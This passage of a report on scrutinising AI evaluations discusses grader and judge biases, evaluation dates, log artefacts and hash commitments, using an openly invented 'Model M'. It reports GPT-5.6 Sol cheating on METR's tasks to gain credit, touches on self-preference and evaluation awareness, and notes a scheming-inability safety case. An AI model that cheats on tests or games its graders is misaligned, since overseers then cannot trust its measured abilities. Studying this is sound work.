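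OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many tests were again too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

The top score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes. The model may also have memorised solutions or guessed what a strict test required, though OpenAI had seen fewer signs of memorised solutions here than in SWE-bench Verified. Either way, strict tests don't simply make the score too low, and adding a fixed number of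 points would not correct it.

OpenAI has a motive to blame the tests when its models fail. But in the earlier audit it named specific problems and showed the relevant tests, so readers can check those examples.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

Even when a grader makes no mistakes, the scoring rule can decide the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard type of harness. Cheating here means gaining credit in a way that the task does not allow. The estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

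| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Sol's outputs are the same in every row, but the highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for a claim about what Sol achieved within the rules, but it may underestimate what Sol could do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating runs as successes credits Sol with work it did not do. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

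METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol would not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so anyone who cites "11.3 hours" as evidence for that conclusion is citing a number METR did not rely on.

The citation should also say how the evaluator detected cheating. A cheating run that goes undetected counts as an ordinary success, so two evaluators could follow the same rule and report different horizons because one searched more carefully.

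### Human raters

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests work that has no answer key. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own fields, and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, expert graders compared outputs from models and people without knowing which was which, and rated one as better than, as good as, or worse than the other. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching human performance in nearly all job sectors.

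The citation needs to include how the evaluator counted ties. Suppose raters judge a model's work better than a human's in 30% of comparisons, as good in 20% and worse in 50%. Either 30% (wins only) or 50% (wins and ties) could appear in a headline as the model's success rate.

Blinding may also fail without anyone noticing, because raters who use AI every day can often recognise its style. An evaluator can test for this by asking the raters to guess the source of each output. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, they could often tell the source despite the blind procedure.

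Ratings are harder to interpret when people assess their own work. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey on model use as evidence about the automation of AI research. METR's (2026) review of the report concluded that the survey results provided little information about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Readers cannot detect most of these problems from the average answer alone, so a citation of a survey needs to include the number of respondents and the exact questions.

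### Judges and their biases

A model judge can assess long transcripts or essays that no simple program could score. Because the judge is also a model, the citation needs to pin its version as well as the tested system's. If the evaluator calls the judge by an alias and the provider points that alias to a different model, scores can change even though the tested model has not. Pinning the judge helps, but Zhu and Zhang's replays, described earlier, show that even a dated model name does not guarantee the same verdict later.

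*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study that measured this bias at 5 to 15 percentage points. Current judges may be more or less biased, but a bias that large could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models. The usual remedy is to show the judge every pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same.

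Zhu and Zhang found a related problem with answer labels. Their judge had to reply "A" or "B", and the choice of which letter meant "correct" biased its readings as strongly as the quality of the solutions did. They then asked each question twice, swapping the meanings of the letters. Let $z^{(+)}$ and $z^{(-)}$ be the log-odds that the judge gives to "correct" under the two arrangements. Half their sum is the corrected reading, and half their difference measures the bias:

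$$z_{\text{sym}} = \frac{z^{(+)} + z^{(-)}}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{map}} = \frac{z^{(+)} - z^{(-)}}{2}$$

Suppose a judge gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct when "A" means correct, but 40% when "B" does. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average, 0.49, is the corrected reading, which corresponds to a 62% chance. The bias is half their difference, 0.90, almost twice the corrected reading. An evaluator who asked only once would pass or fail the answer depending on which letter meant correct.

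Averaging removes most of this bias, but Zhu and Zhang's judge was still unreliable. They also gave it solutions with inserted errors of known size, and its scores reflected the type of error rather than the size. A large gap between two of a judge's scores may therefore not mean a large difference in quality.

Judges can also favour longer replies, and replies from their own model family. The second tendency, *self-preference*, is difficult to measure because a judge may rate its own family highly for good reason. The evaluator needs a trusted standard to separate bias from quality. If $J$ is the share of outputs that the judge passes and $H$ the share that experts pass, self-preference towards family $A$ over family $B$ is

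$$S = (J_A - H_A) - (J_B - H_B)$$

In an invented example, a judge model from family $A$ passes 70% of $A$'s outputs and 55% of $B$'s. Experts who grade the same outputs pass 66% and 58%, respectively. The judge's 15-point gap is 8 points of real difference and 7 points of self-preference.

This calculation works because everyone grades the same stored outputs. A fresh run for each grader would mix differences between graders with ordinary variation in the model's answers. The effect of changing the grader may be large. Aigazine, a small news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on a benchmark of scientific work rose 17 points above the automatic grader's after researchers manually inspected the tasks it had completed. The site compares the corrected score of over 90% with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the researchers did not inspect Sonnet's outputs in the same way, part of that gap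 could come from the change of grader.

A judge's verdict is easier to check if it comes with evidence. The Princeton researchers used a language model to look for rule violations, such as incorrect refunds, in agents' transcripts, and required it to quote the passage showing each one. A reviewer can look up the quoted passage in seconds, but would still need to read further to find violations the judge missed.

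### Panels

Lucas and colleagues recommend using several judges to reduce the influence of any one judge's bias. How much this helps depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts and whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes 5% of failed outputs. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote wrongly passes 0.7%, or between one and two of Model M's 192 failures. If an output needs just one of the three votes to pass, the rate is 14%, or about 27 of the 192. If all three judges make identical mistakes, the rate is 5% under either rule. Three judges from one model family might make nearly identical mistakes.

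OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro had two groups of graders review the same tasks, and their estimates of how much of the benchmark was broken differed by almost 7 percentage points. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Together they found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249, or 34.1%. The two groups disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agents and researcher.

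The two counts are not fully independent. The same filter selected the tasks for both, and the engineers knew these tasks had been flagged as suspicious and could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own first opinion. Neither group re-examined the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared, so both may have undercounted the broken ones. "About 30%" is a reasonable summary of the two numbers, but their closeness is weak evidence of how many broken tasks the filter missed.

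### When a developer's model grades the developer

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, and that Anthropic worked from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, so Claude graded its own contribution.

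Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the public needs more information as the world considers slowing AI development. Disclosing the grader helps make that information usable, because a reader who knows that Claude rated Claude can allow for self-preference. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

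The disclosure does not settle how far to trust the trend. If the same Claude version rated both months with the same prompt, a constant bias would affect both figures and could hardly produce a rise from under 1% to 26%. If a newer version rated August, some of the increase could come from more generous scoring. A change in record-keeping could have a similar effect, such as agents now writing more of the records and describing their own role in more detail. Anthropic could test for this by having one pinned judge, and a few people who don't know the dates, rate a mix of records from both months.

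Anthropic has conflicting interests, so it is hard to guess the direction of any bias from its motives alone. A high index advertises Claude's abilities to customers and investors, but it also suggests that the company is closer to a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, by which point it plans to have further security and monitoring measures in place.

First-party grading has practical advantages. A developer can read confidential records that it would not send to a competitor's judge, and its staff understand what the work involved. It can also repeat the measurement every month at little cost. But the developer chooses the judge, the rubric and the sample, and outsiders cannot see the alternatives it rejected. If other companies publish their own versions of the index, as Anthropic hopes, and each uses its own model as the judge, differences between their results would partly reflect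 differences between the judges.

Outside graders avoid some of these conflicts but often depend on the developer for access. METR evaluated Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

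A larger outside assessment had the same problem. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other companies speed up too. That is a serious reason to withhold them, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

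The choice of grader already matters for Anthropic's threshold. Under the policy, the threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a stock market filing in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but wrote in her own name and had not seen the unredacted report. METR's range extends well below a factor of 2 and its baseline is a year earlier, so its estimate alone does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

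Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could verify measures such as the index. A more modest option for most evaluations is for the developer to grade the outputs itself, then let outsiders choose a random sample and regrade it without seeing the original scores. The outsiders would need access to the records but would not have to repeat the whole test.

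### Model M's grader

The invented record for Model M separates the evaluator from the grader and includes a check of this kind.

| Field | Entry for Model M |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | The developer's safety team |
| Grader | A script, with its commit hash |
| Matching rule | Removes spaces and punctuation from both ends of M's final answer, then requires an exact match |
| Answer key | 200 random strings, each confirmed with a reference solution |
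| Cheating | Counts as failure; a judge screened all 200 transcripts, and staff cleared the six it flagged |
| Screening judge | A dated snapshot of another company's model, with its prompt and settings on file |
| Check by experts | Two outside engineers read all 8 successes and 60 random failures without seeing the script's verdicts, and agreed with the script on all 68 |

A random string is hard to guess, so the script is unlikely to pass a failed attempt by accident. It could more easily fail a successful one, for instance if M found the string but left it out of its final answer. Two such mistakes would mean that M's true score is at the 5% threshold. If the script made exactly two, there is a 47% chance that neither was among the 60 failures the engineers read. The reviewer should ask them to read the other 132.

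## Covered dates: when the evidence was produced and how long it holds

A reviewer who accepts the count of 8 successes out of 200 still has to decide whether it describes the system she is dealing with today. Citations usually give one date, such as "METR, May 2026", which could stand for any of these:

| Date | What a reviewer can infer from it |
|---|---|
| Test window, from first run to last | Which state of a hosted service produced the outputs, and which state of the web if the model could use it |
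| Model release | When the public could first use the model, and whether the evaluator tested it before then |
| Task version | Which other results come from the same tasks |
| Training-data cutoff | Which tasks or solutions the model could have seen in training |
| Publication | The latest date on which the tests could have ended |
| Renewal | How long the developer will rely on the result without new tests |

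The publication date is the easiest to find, but it reveals the least about the system.

### Mythos Preview: tested in March, listed in May

METR added "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" to its tracker on 8 May 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR had tested an early version of the model during a limited window in March. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* dates Mythos Preview to 7 April. A citation that gives only "May 2026" therefore dates the measurement about two months too late and implies that METR tested the version Anthropic announced. Readers of the tracker's log have only the word "early" to warn them, and they can't learn from it how the two versions differed.

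Delays like this are normal. METR publishes an estimate only when the model is public and it is confident in the figure. The runs take about a day in theory, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspected cheating, so an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR also warns that its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models. The page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without an estimate, so the highest estimate on a given date may not belong to the most capable model available then.

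The March result still supports the claim that AI systems can complete some software tasks that take an expert a full working day, because newer models don't change what an earlier one did. It doesn't show the most that AI systems can do now. Even in March it was weak evidence of that limit, because it lay at the edge of what METR's old task suite could measure, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models behind the company's recent acceleration finished training between July and October.

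The March figure also does not cover open-ended research. In one of the open-ended tasks that METR added in November, models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

Evidence that a model *can* do something generally holds over time, but a better harness or a newer model may overturn evidence that it *can't*, such as Model M's 4%.

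### A biology trial from the summer of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the trial ended.

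The available models changed during the trial. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August, in time for at most 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in time for 5. The result describes access to whichever models the three companies offered that summer, so citing it as a test of GPT-5 would be wrong.

The trial still supports the claim that high scores on biology benchmarks do not by themselves show that a model will help novices in a laboratory. It also gives later trials a baseline. It is not evidence that today's models give novices little help. Hong and colleagues point to newer models specialised in biology and to users' growing skill, and caution against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

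The trial leaves a lot of uncertainty even about mid-2025 models. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A company that cites the trial to show that its current model is harmless therefore mistakes an inconclusive result for a negative one, and wrongly applies it to a model that didn't exist at the time.

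Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began, but they lowered the success threshold for virus production after it ended. They made the change before unblinding, when they did not yet know which group each participant was in, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one group.

### Why one day is not enough

A citation should give the whole test window because a hosted model can change between the first run and the last. Suppose Model M's developer ran 40 tasks a day for five days, in random order, and 7 of the 8 successes came in the first three days. M scored 5.8% on those days and 1.3% on the last two. Even if the model hadn't changed, at least 7 of the 8 successes would fall in the first three days about 10% of the time, so the split is only weak evidence of a change. The drop isn't visible if the citation says only "March 2026", but a reviewer with a timestamp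 for every run can see it and check whether it coincided with an update.

During a staged rollout, such as GPT-4o's in April 2025, the time alone does not identify the version, so the evaluator also needs to record the account, the region and the returned model name.

Tasks that use the live web can also change during the evaluation. A page that M needs may disappear on the second day, or someone may publish a solution on the third. The evaluator can save copies of the pages M visited, but a later run with only those copies is a slightly different test, because M might have looked for pages that weren't saved.

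### Task dates and training cutoffs

A model's score is *contaminated* if the model saw the tasks or their solutions during training. Dates can sometimes rule this out. Let $d_s$ be the earliest date on which anyone outside the test's authors could have obtained a solution, $d_c$ the date of the newest training data, and $d_e$ the last day of the test window. The model cannot have copied a leaked solution if

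$$d_s > d_c \ \text{ (no web access)}, \qquad d_s > \max(d_c, d_e) \ \text{ (web access)}$$

The second condition is stricter because a model with web access could look up a solution during the test.

Both $d_s$ and $d_c$ are easy to get wrong. A published cutoff may describe only pre-training, while fine-tuning adds newer data. A benchmark may be released long after $d_s$. For example, OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but its problems came from open-source projects that had already published the fixes. Testing can also expose private tasks, because a hosting company might store the requests and someone might later train on them. METR therefore uses only hosts that retain no data when it runs its private tasks on open models.

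A new task version can reduce contamination, but it makes old scores harder to compare, as METR's switch to Time Horizon 1.1 showed.

### When the provider retires the model

Providers usually announce a model's *deprecation* first and shut off access later, when they retire it. After retirement, outsiders can no longer run old or new tests on the model. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, found that a host had withdrawn ten of fifteen models within about ten weeks of the measurements. Sarkar also cites a 2024 case in which two researchers could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own study because OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-003, although their data and code remained open to inspection.

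Preserved weights would make a re-run possible in principle. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That protects against deletion, but a reviewer also needs someone to load the weights with the original system prompt, filters and serving software, and to let her send requests. If only the developer can do this, it can repeat its own result, but a different team can't reproduce it. A programme that gave researchers access to retired models would solve this problem, but it would require maintaining old software and reserving some hardware.

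A developer can stop offering an open-weight model, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. If new evidence shows that the model is more dangerous than the developer thought, the developer can correct its claim, but people can still use those copies.

### Expiry dates and triggers

An expiry date forces the developer to re-examine the evidence even when nobody has noticed a change, and the developer can't easily avoid this by arguing that a change was immaterial. But any fixed period is somewhat arbitrary and can suit the evidence badly. If the biology trial's results had expired six months after its last session, they would have been valid for only four days after publication. An alias could start pointing to a different model version the day after a test, which would make six months far too long.

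TAIRC prefers to combine scheduled monitoring with *triggers*, which are events that require a new test. These include a new snapshot, a redirected alias, a revised system prompt, a new tool and an unexplained shift in the system's behaviour. The new test can range from a short check of the affected part to a full re-evaluation.

Some triggers for retesting come from outside the developer's system. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing the settings, so anyone who had cited that score as a limit on the model's abilities would have needed to test again. A developer that checks only its own change log would miss a better method that someone else published.

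TAIRC also describes an evaluation as having a "half-life". The term makes more sense for an outsider who can't see when the model changes than for a pinned snapshot, where evidence can hold for months and then fail all at once. If material changes arrive at random, once every four months on average, the probability that none has occurred after $t$ months is $e^{-t/4}$. This falls to 50% after 2.8 months and to 22% after six. The outsider therefore needs an expiry date, while the developer knows when it changes something and can rely more on triggers.

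A safety margin can also determine the time between tests. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for dangerous capabilities. If a model stays below it, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical level either. If $a$ is the alert threshold, $L$ the critical level, $g$ the fastest plausible growth per month and $T$ the months between tests, this assumption requires

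$$a + gT < L$$

The interval therefore has to shrink when progress speeds up. At the roughly doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a margin designed to last six months would last about three. The external review recommends that reviewers ask developers to justify how long a safety case remains valid, which DeepMind's safety case did not do. The review also recommends that the case describe what behaviour would invalidate it.

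### Model M's dates

The invented record for Model M combines an expiry date with triggers.

| Date | Entry for Model M |
|---|---|
| Test window | 9 to 13 March 2026, with a timestamp for every run |
| Weights fixed | 2 March |
| Release | 23 March |
| Task version | 1.2, completed on 12 January; the tasks have never left the developer's servers |
| Training-data cutoff | October 2025 for pre-training, 20 February 2026 for fine-tuning |
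| Publication | 23 March |
| Renewal | 13 September, or earlier after a trigger |
| Triggers | New weights; web access or other new tools for customers; a credible report that M solved a task it failed in March |
| Retirement | Not before March 2027; the developer will keep the weights for five years and run tests for outside reviewers on request |

A change to the misuse filter is not on the list because the developer ran the test with the filter off. One newly solved task triggers a new test because M is only two successes below the threshold.

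The developer kept collecting fine-tuning data for more than five weeks after the 200 tasks were created, so some tasks could have entered that data by accident. If M had learned the solutions, its score would probably be too high, which is a safe error for this claim. But if the developer had used the tasks as examples of requests to refuse, the score could be too low. The reviewer should ask for the fine-tuning data to be searched for these tasks.

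If no trigger comes first, the developer also has to decide what to run in September. TAIRC recommends a frozen set of tasks to detect changes and a second set that evolves to cover new risks. The 200 tasks could serve as the frozen set. But repeating the March test exactly, on the same snapshot, would mainly confirm that M still behaves as it did. To renew the claim that M stays under the threshold, the developer would also need new tasks and the strongest harness available by then.

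## Inspectable artefacts: what a reviewer can open

A reviewer can check Model M's 4% figure for herself only if she can open the files behind it. An evaluation produces these artefacts at every stage, and they are listed here in roughly the order a run creates them. Each can reveal a mistake that would be hard to find from the others.

| Artefact | What it contains | A mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
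| Task files | The exercises and everything needed to set them up | The target machine never held the secret string |
| Prompts | The templates, before the harness fills them in | The harness dropped a line of the instructions |
| Harness commit | The exact version of the harness code | A rule ended the run whenever M repeated a command, so M seemed to give up |
| Container image and dependency lockfile | A packaged copy of the software environment, and the exact version of each library | An update had closed the security hole that M was supposed to use |
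| Request and response logs | The raw traffic between harness and model | Another model answered some requests |
| Full transcripts | Everything M wrote and everything its tools returned | M's tools crashed |
| Grader outputs | Each verdict, with the text that the grader judged | The script read the wrong line of M's answer |
| Per-task scores | One row per task | The total counts one task twice and omits another |
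| Exclusion log | What the developer left out, when and why | The developer removed tasks after seeing their results |
| Analysis code | The program that turns scores into the published number | The program divided by the wrong total |

Analysis code can change a reported score even when the raw results are the same. Batzner and colleagues compared two programs that calculate perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Both programs take the model's total error $L$ and report $e^{L/N}$, but $N$ is the number of tokens in the first and the number of words in the second. For the same Llama-2-7B predictions, the first program reports 5.47 and the second reports 8.79.

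### Checking a result without the model

With the per-task scores, a reviewer can recount the successes in minutes. She can also look for dropped tasks by comparing the task IDs in the scores with those in the task files.

Batzner and colleagues made a similar comparison by rerunning three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework. They could not compare the results on one benchmark because the official run and the rerun had selected different examples. Both had followed the same recipe, but the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another benchmark, the Pythia models scored zero in the official run because their replies were empty, but in the rerun they produced replies and scored low but above zero. A reviewer could have found the empty replies by opening the official outputs, without running Pythia.

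Re-grading stored outputs takes more care, because Inspect's command for re-scoring a log runs code that the log names. *Log Files*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect, warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. A reviewer who doesn't trust the developer should re-score on an isolated machine or write her own scoring script.

Reading the transcripts of failed tasks takes longest. A 100,000-token transcript is about as long as a novel, and M failed 192 tasks. Software can search the transcripts first. UK AISI's *Analysis* mentions scans for refusals, misconfigured environments and signs that the model recognised it was being tested (evaluation awareness).

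Suppose the reviewer's search shows that 12 of M's 192 failures ended when the command line crashed. The developer's restart rule covered only crashes before M's first action, so the script counted these 12 as failures. The two outside engineers who read 60 failures probably saw about four of the crashes, but the developer had asked them only whether M found the string.

Leaving out the 12 crashed tasks gives 8 of 188, or 4.3%, which is still under the threshold. But the crashes may not be random. The command line might be more likely to crash during a demanding attack, when M could be close to succeeding. Rerunning the 12 tasks would be better, since two successes would put M at the threshold. At a success rate of 4.3% per task, the chance of two or more is about 9%.

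UK AISI's *inspect log* describes two Inspect commands for handling a crashed task without rerunning it. The "exclude" command leaves the task out of the score, which gives M 4.3%. The "zero" command gives the task the score of an agent that does nothing, which leaves M at 4%. The evaluator has to run such an agent to get this score, presumably because doing nothing can earn credit on some tests, such as a test of whether a model avoids harmful actions. Both commands keep the earlier score and record who made the change and why.

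### The fields of an Inspect log

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields that Inspect records. The main ones are:

| Part of the log | Main fields | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| `eval` | Task version, task IDs, model, limits, code commit, package versions | Whether the run followed the stated protocol |
| `plan` | The steps of the run and the generation settings | How the harness used the model |
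| `results` | Total and completed tasks, scored and unscored tasks, metrics | Whether the average covers every task |
| `stats` | Start and end times, token use | The test window |
| `samples` | For each task: input, correct answer, messages, tool events, output, scores, errors, and any limit that stopped the run | Why the model failed |
| `config_updates` and `log_updates` | Changes to settings during the run, and to tags and metadata afterwards, with author and time | Whether the opening settings applied throughout |

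A reviewer may not be able to recover the code that ran from the commit hash in the log, because the evaluator's copy may have contained changes or extra files that were not in the commit. Inspect adds a "dirty" flag when this happens. The limits in the `eval` part are those set at the start of the run, so if the developer had raised M's token limit on the third day, the new value would be in `config_updates`.

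Each task's record also lists any *model fallbacks*, in which another model took over from the requested one. A reviewer may not be able to examine the raw traffic, because UK AISI says that Inspect, by default, saves the full request and response only for the first few calls per model and for failed calls, to save storage. Except in batch mode, it saves request IDs from several major providers even when it doesn't save the full call. An outside evaluator could later ask the provider to confirm that it received those requests. This would not be an independent check on Model M, because its developer is also the provider.

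The software that writes or reads the log can have bugs. One list of fixes from UK AISI includes one that prevents an agent's commands from bypassing transcript recording and another for a log reader that missed some tasks. A reviewer can use the package versions in a log to tell whether the run predates such a fix.

### Every Eval Ever and Croissant Tasks

An Inspect log describes a run on Inspect. The format of Batzner and colleagues, Every Eval Ever, can also hold results from other frameworks, leaderboards and papers. It has five blocks:

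- **Source:** who produced the result, their relationship to the model's developer, and whether the record comes from a run or from a document.
- **Model:** its standardised name and how the evaluator accessed it.
- **Settings:** for example, temperature and the number of samples. The record marks unknown settings as missing and does not assume a default.
- **Results:** the scores, their uncertainty and how to read them. For instance, 0.31 is good on a toxicity measure where lower is better, but poor on a coding test.
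- **Individual outputs:** the optional companion file, which has one row per task and can include an agent's tool calls.

The format has few required fields so that contributors can add older or incomplete results. A record must include its creation time, but the evaluation time is optional, so a reviewer may not be able to tell from a valid record which version of a hosted model the evaluator tested. If there is a companion file, the record can include its row count and checksum, which let the reviewer detect missing rows or later changes.

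Converting a log to this format can also change its contents. The converter for Inspect may replace a model alias with the dated name returned in the responses, which helps the reader. But if a task has no score, the converter creates one by comparing the output with the reference answer, so the evaluator should also keep the original log.

A common format also makes the evidence easier to find. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can display a score on a model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record.

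Croissant Tasks, a format from Benjelloun and colleagues, uses placeholders called *specs* to mark the open fields in a problem file. A solution file must name the problem it addresses, replace the specs with real data, and identify the model or code that did the task. Every result pairs a metric with a value. The format can store settings such as temperature in an `ExecutionConfig` record and run logs in an `ExecutionTrace` record.

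An automatic check of a solution file can't establish that its contents are true. The file can also refer to the model's outputs by a random identifier instead of an address, so it could presumably pass the check even if a reviewer couldn't open those outputs.

In a trial on five benchmark papers, an AI agent's first drafts of the task files covered 97.4% of the required fields on average. A coding agent implemented 97.1% of the evaluation metrics correctly from these files alone, compared with 90% from the papers. The entire difference came from one benchmark, on brain scans, so this is only weak evidence that the files work better than the papers. The coding agent sometimes replaced a complicated scoring rule with a simpler one, which a reviewer might not notice without reading its code.

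### Sealing a file with a hash

Before a run, a developer can publish a file's content hash, such as a SHA-256 value, to commit to the file without revealing it. The developer later gives the file to a reviewer, who computes the hash again. If the two values match, the reviewer can be confident that the file is the original, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 value.

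Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, but they may be able to guess what the file says. Suppose that the developer seals a file containing only its prediction of M's score. There are 201 possible scores, so anyone could hash all of them and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer joins a long random string $r$ to the file $m$ before applying the hash function $H$:

$$h = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

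It publishes $h$ and keeps $r$ secret until it reveals the file.

Model M's developer sealed the task files, the scoring script and the rule for crashes on 6 March, three days before the first run. It can't now remove a task and claim it was never there, or invent a more convenient rule for crashes after seeing which tasks they affected. Reuel and colleagues limit their evaluation cards to what appears in published artefacts and leave such advance commitments to preregistration systems.

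A hash does not show that the sealed tasks are any good, or that the harness used them. To check that the harness used them, the reviewer has to compare the task files with the transcripts. The developer could also seal several versions of a file and later reveal only the one that suits it, unless it has to register every hash in one public place. An independent register would also give each hash a trustworthy date. If the developer loses or deletes the file, nobody can recover it from the hash.

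The developer can also seal the logs as soon as the run ends. A matching hash then shows that nobody has altered them since, but not that they were genuine in the first place. The seal is useful even though Inspect keeps an edit history, because a dishonest developer could rewrite that history along with the scores. The developer should seal a separate copy, since the "exclude" and "zero" commands rewrite the log file, which changes its hash.

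With one hash for all 200 transcripts, the reviewer needs every transcript to check any of them. If the developer hashes each message separately, each with its own random string, it can withhold a sensitive message and the reviewer can still check the rest.

### Reasons for withholding artefacts

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators share as much as possible by default. At a minimum, they should explain the purpose of the test, the method, the system tested, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. The institute also lists three kinds of material that they may need to withhold: hazardous data, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data.

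Model M's tasks are partly hazardous because their reference solutions explain how to carry out attacks. For such data, ISED suggests publishing metadata, a description of how the evaluator created and validated the tasks, and possibly synthetic examples. Synthetic examples can show readers what the tasks look like, but not whether the real tasks are solvable.

Contamination is a reason to withhold even harmless tasks. Evaluators can put a *canary string*, a unique piece of text, in published tasks to help detect whether a model has trained on them, but this doesn't reliably keep the tasks out of training data. ISED therefore recommends keeping some tasks private and using them as a control. For example, if M's developer published 50 randomly chosen tasks and a later model solved 15 of them but only 15 of the 150 private ones, contamination would be a likely explanation. How much to withhold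 is still debated, but ISED argues that it has to be a large proportion, because developers can use published tasks to generate similar training data.

ISED's list does not include trade secrets or privacy, but both can be good reasons to withhold artefacts. Raw logs may contain a confidential system prompt or the model's private reasoning, and a competitor could learn from either. Tasks based on real conversations may contain personal information, and grading records may name the human raters. Evaluators can usually remove names without affecting the score, but they may be unable to remove the model's reasoning without hiding why the model failed.

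ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the model's developer. A vetted reviewer could, for example, read M's tasks on the developer's servers and publish what she found. She should also state which files she opened, how she selected them and whether the developer could change her text. Readers still have to trust her judgement, as they do with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

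If the developer can release only a redacted sample, the reviewer should choose it at random after the developer has sealed the full set. Otherwise the developer could choose the transcripts that look best. Even then, a small sample can miss failures. If the reviewer reads 20 of M's 200 transcripts, she has a 27% chance of seeing none of the 12 crashes. If she reads 40, the chance is about 6%.

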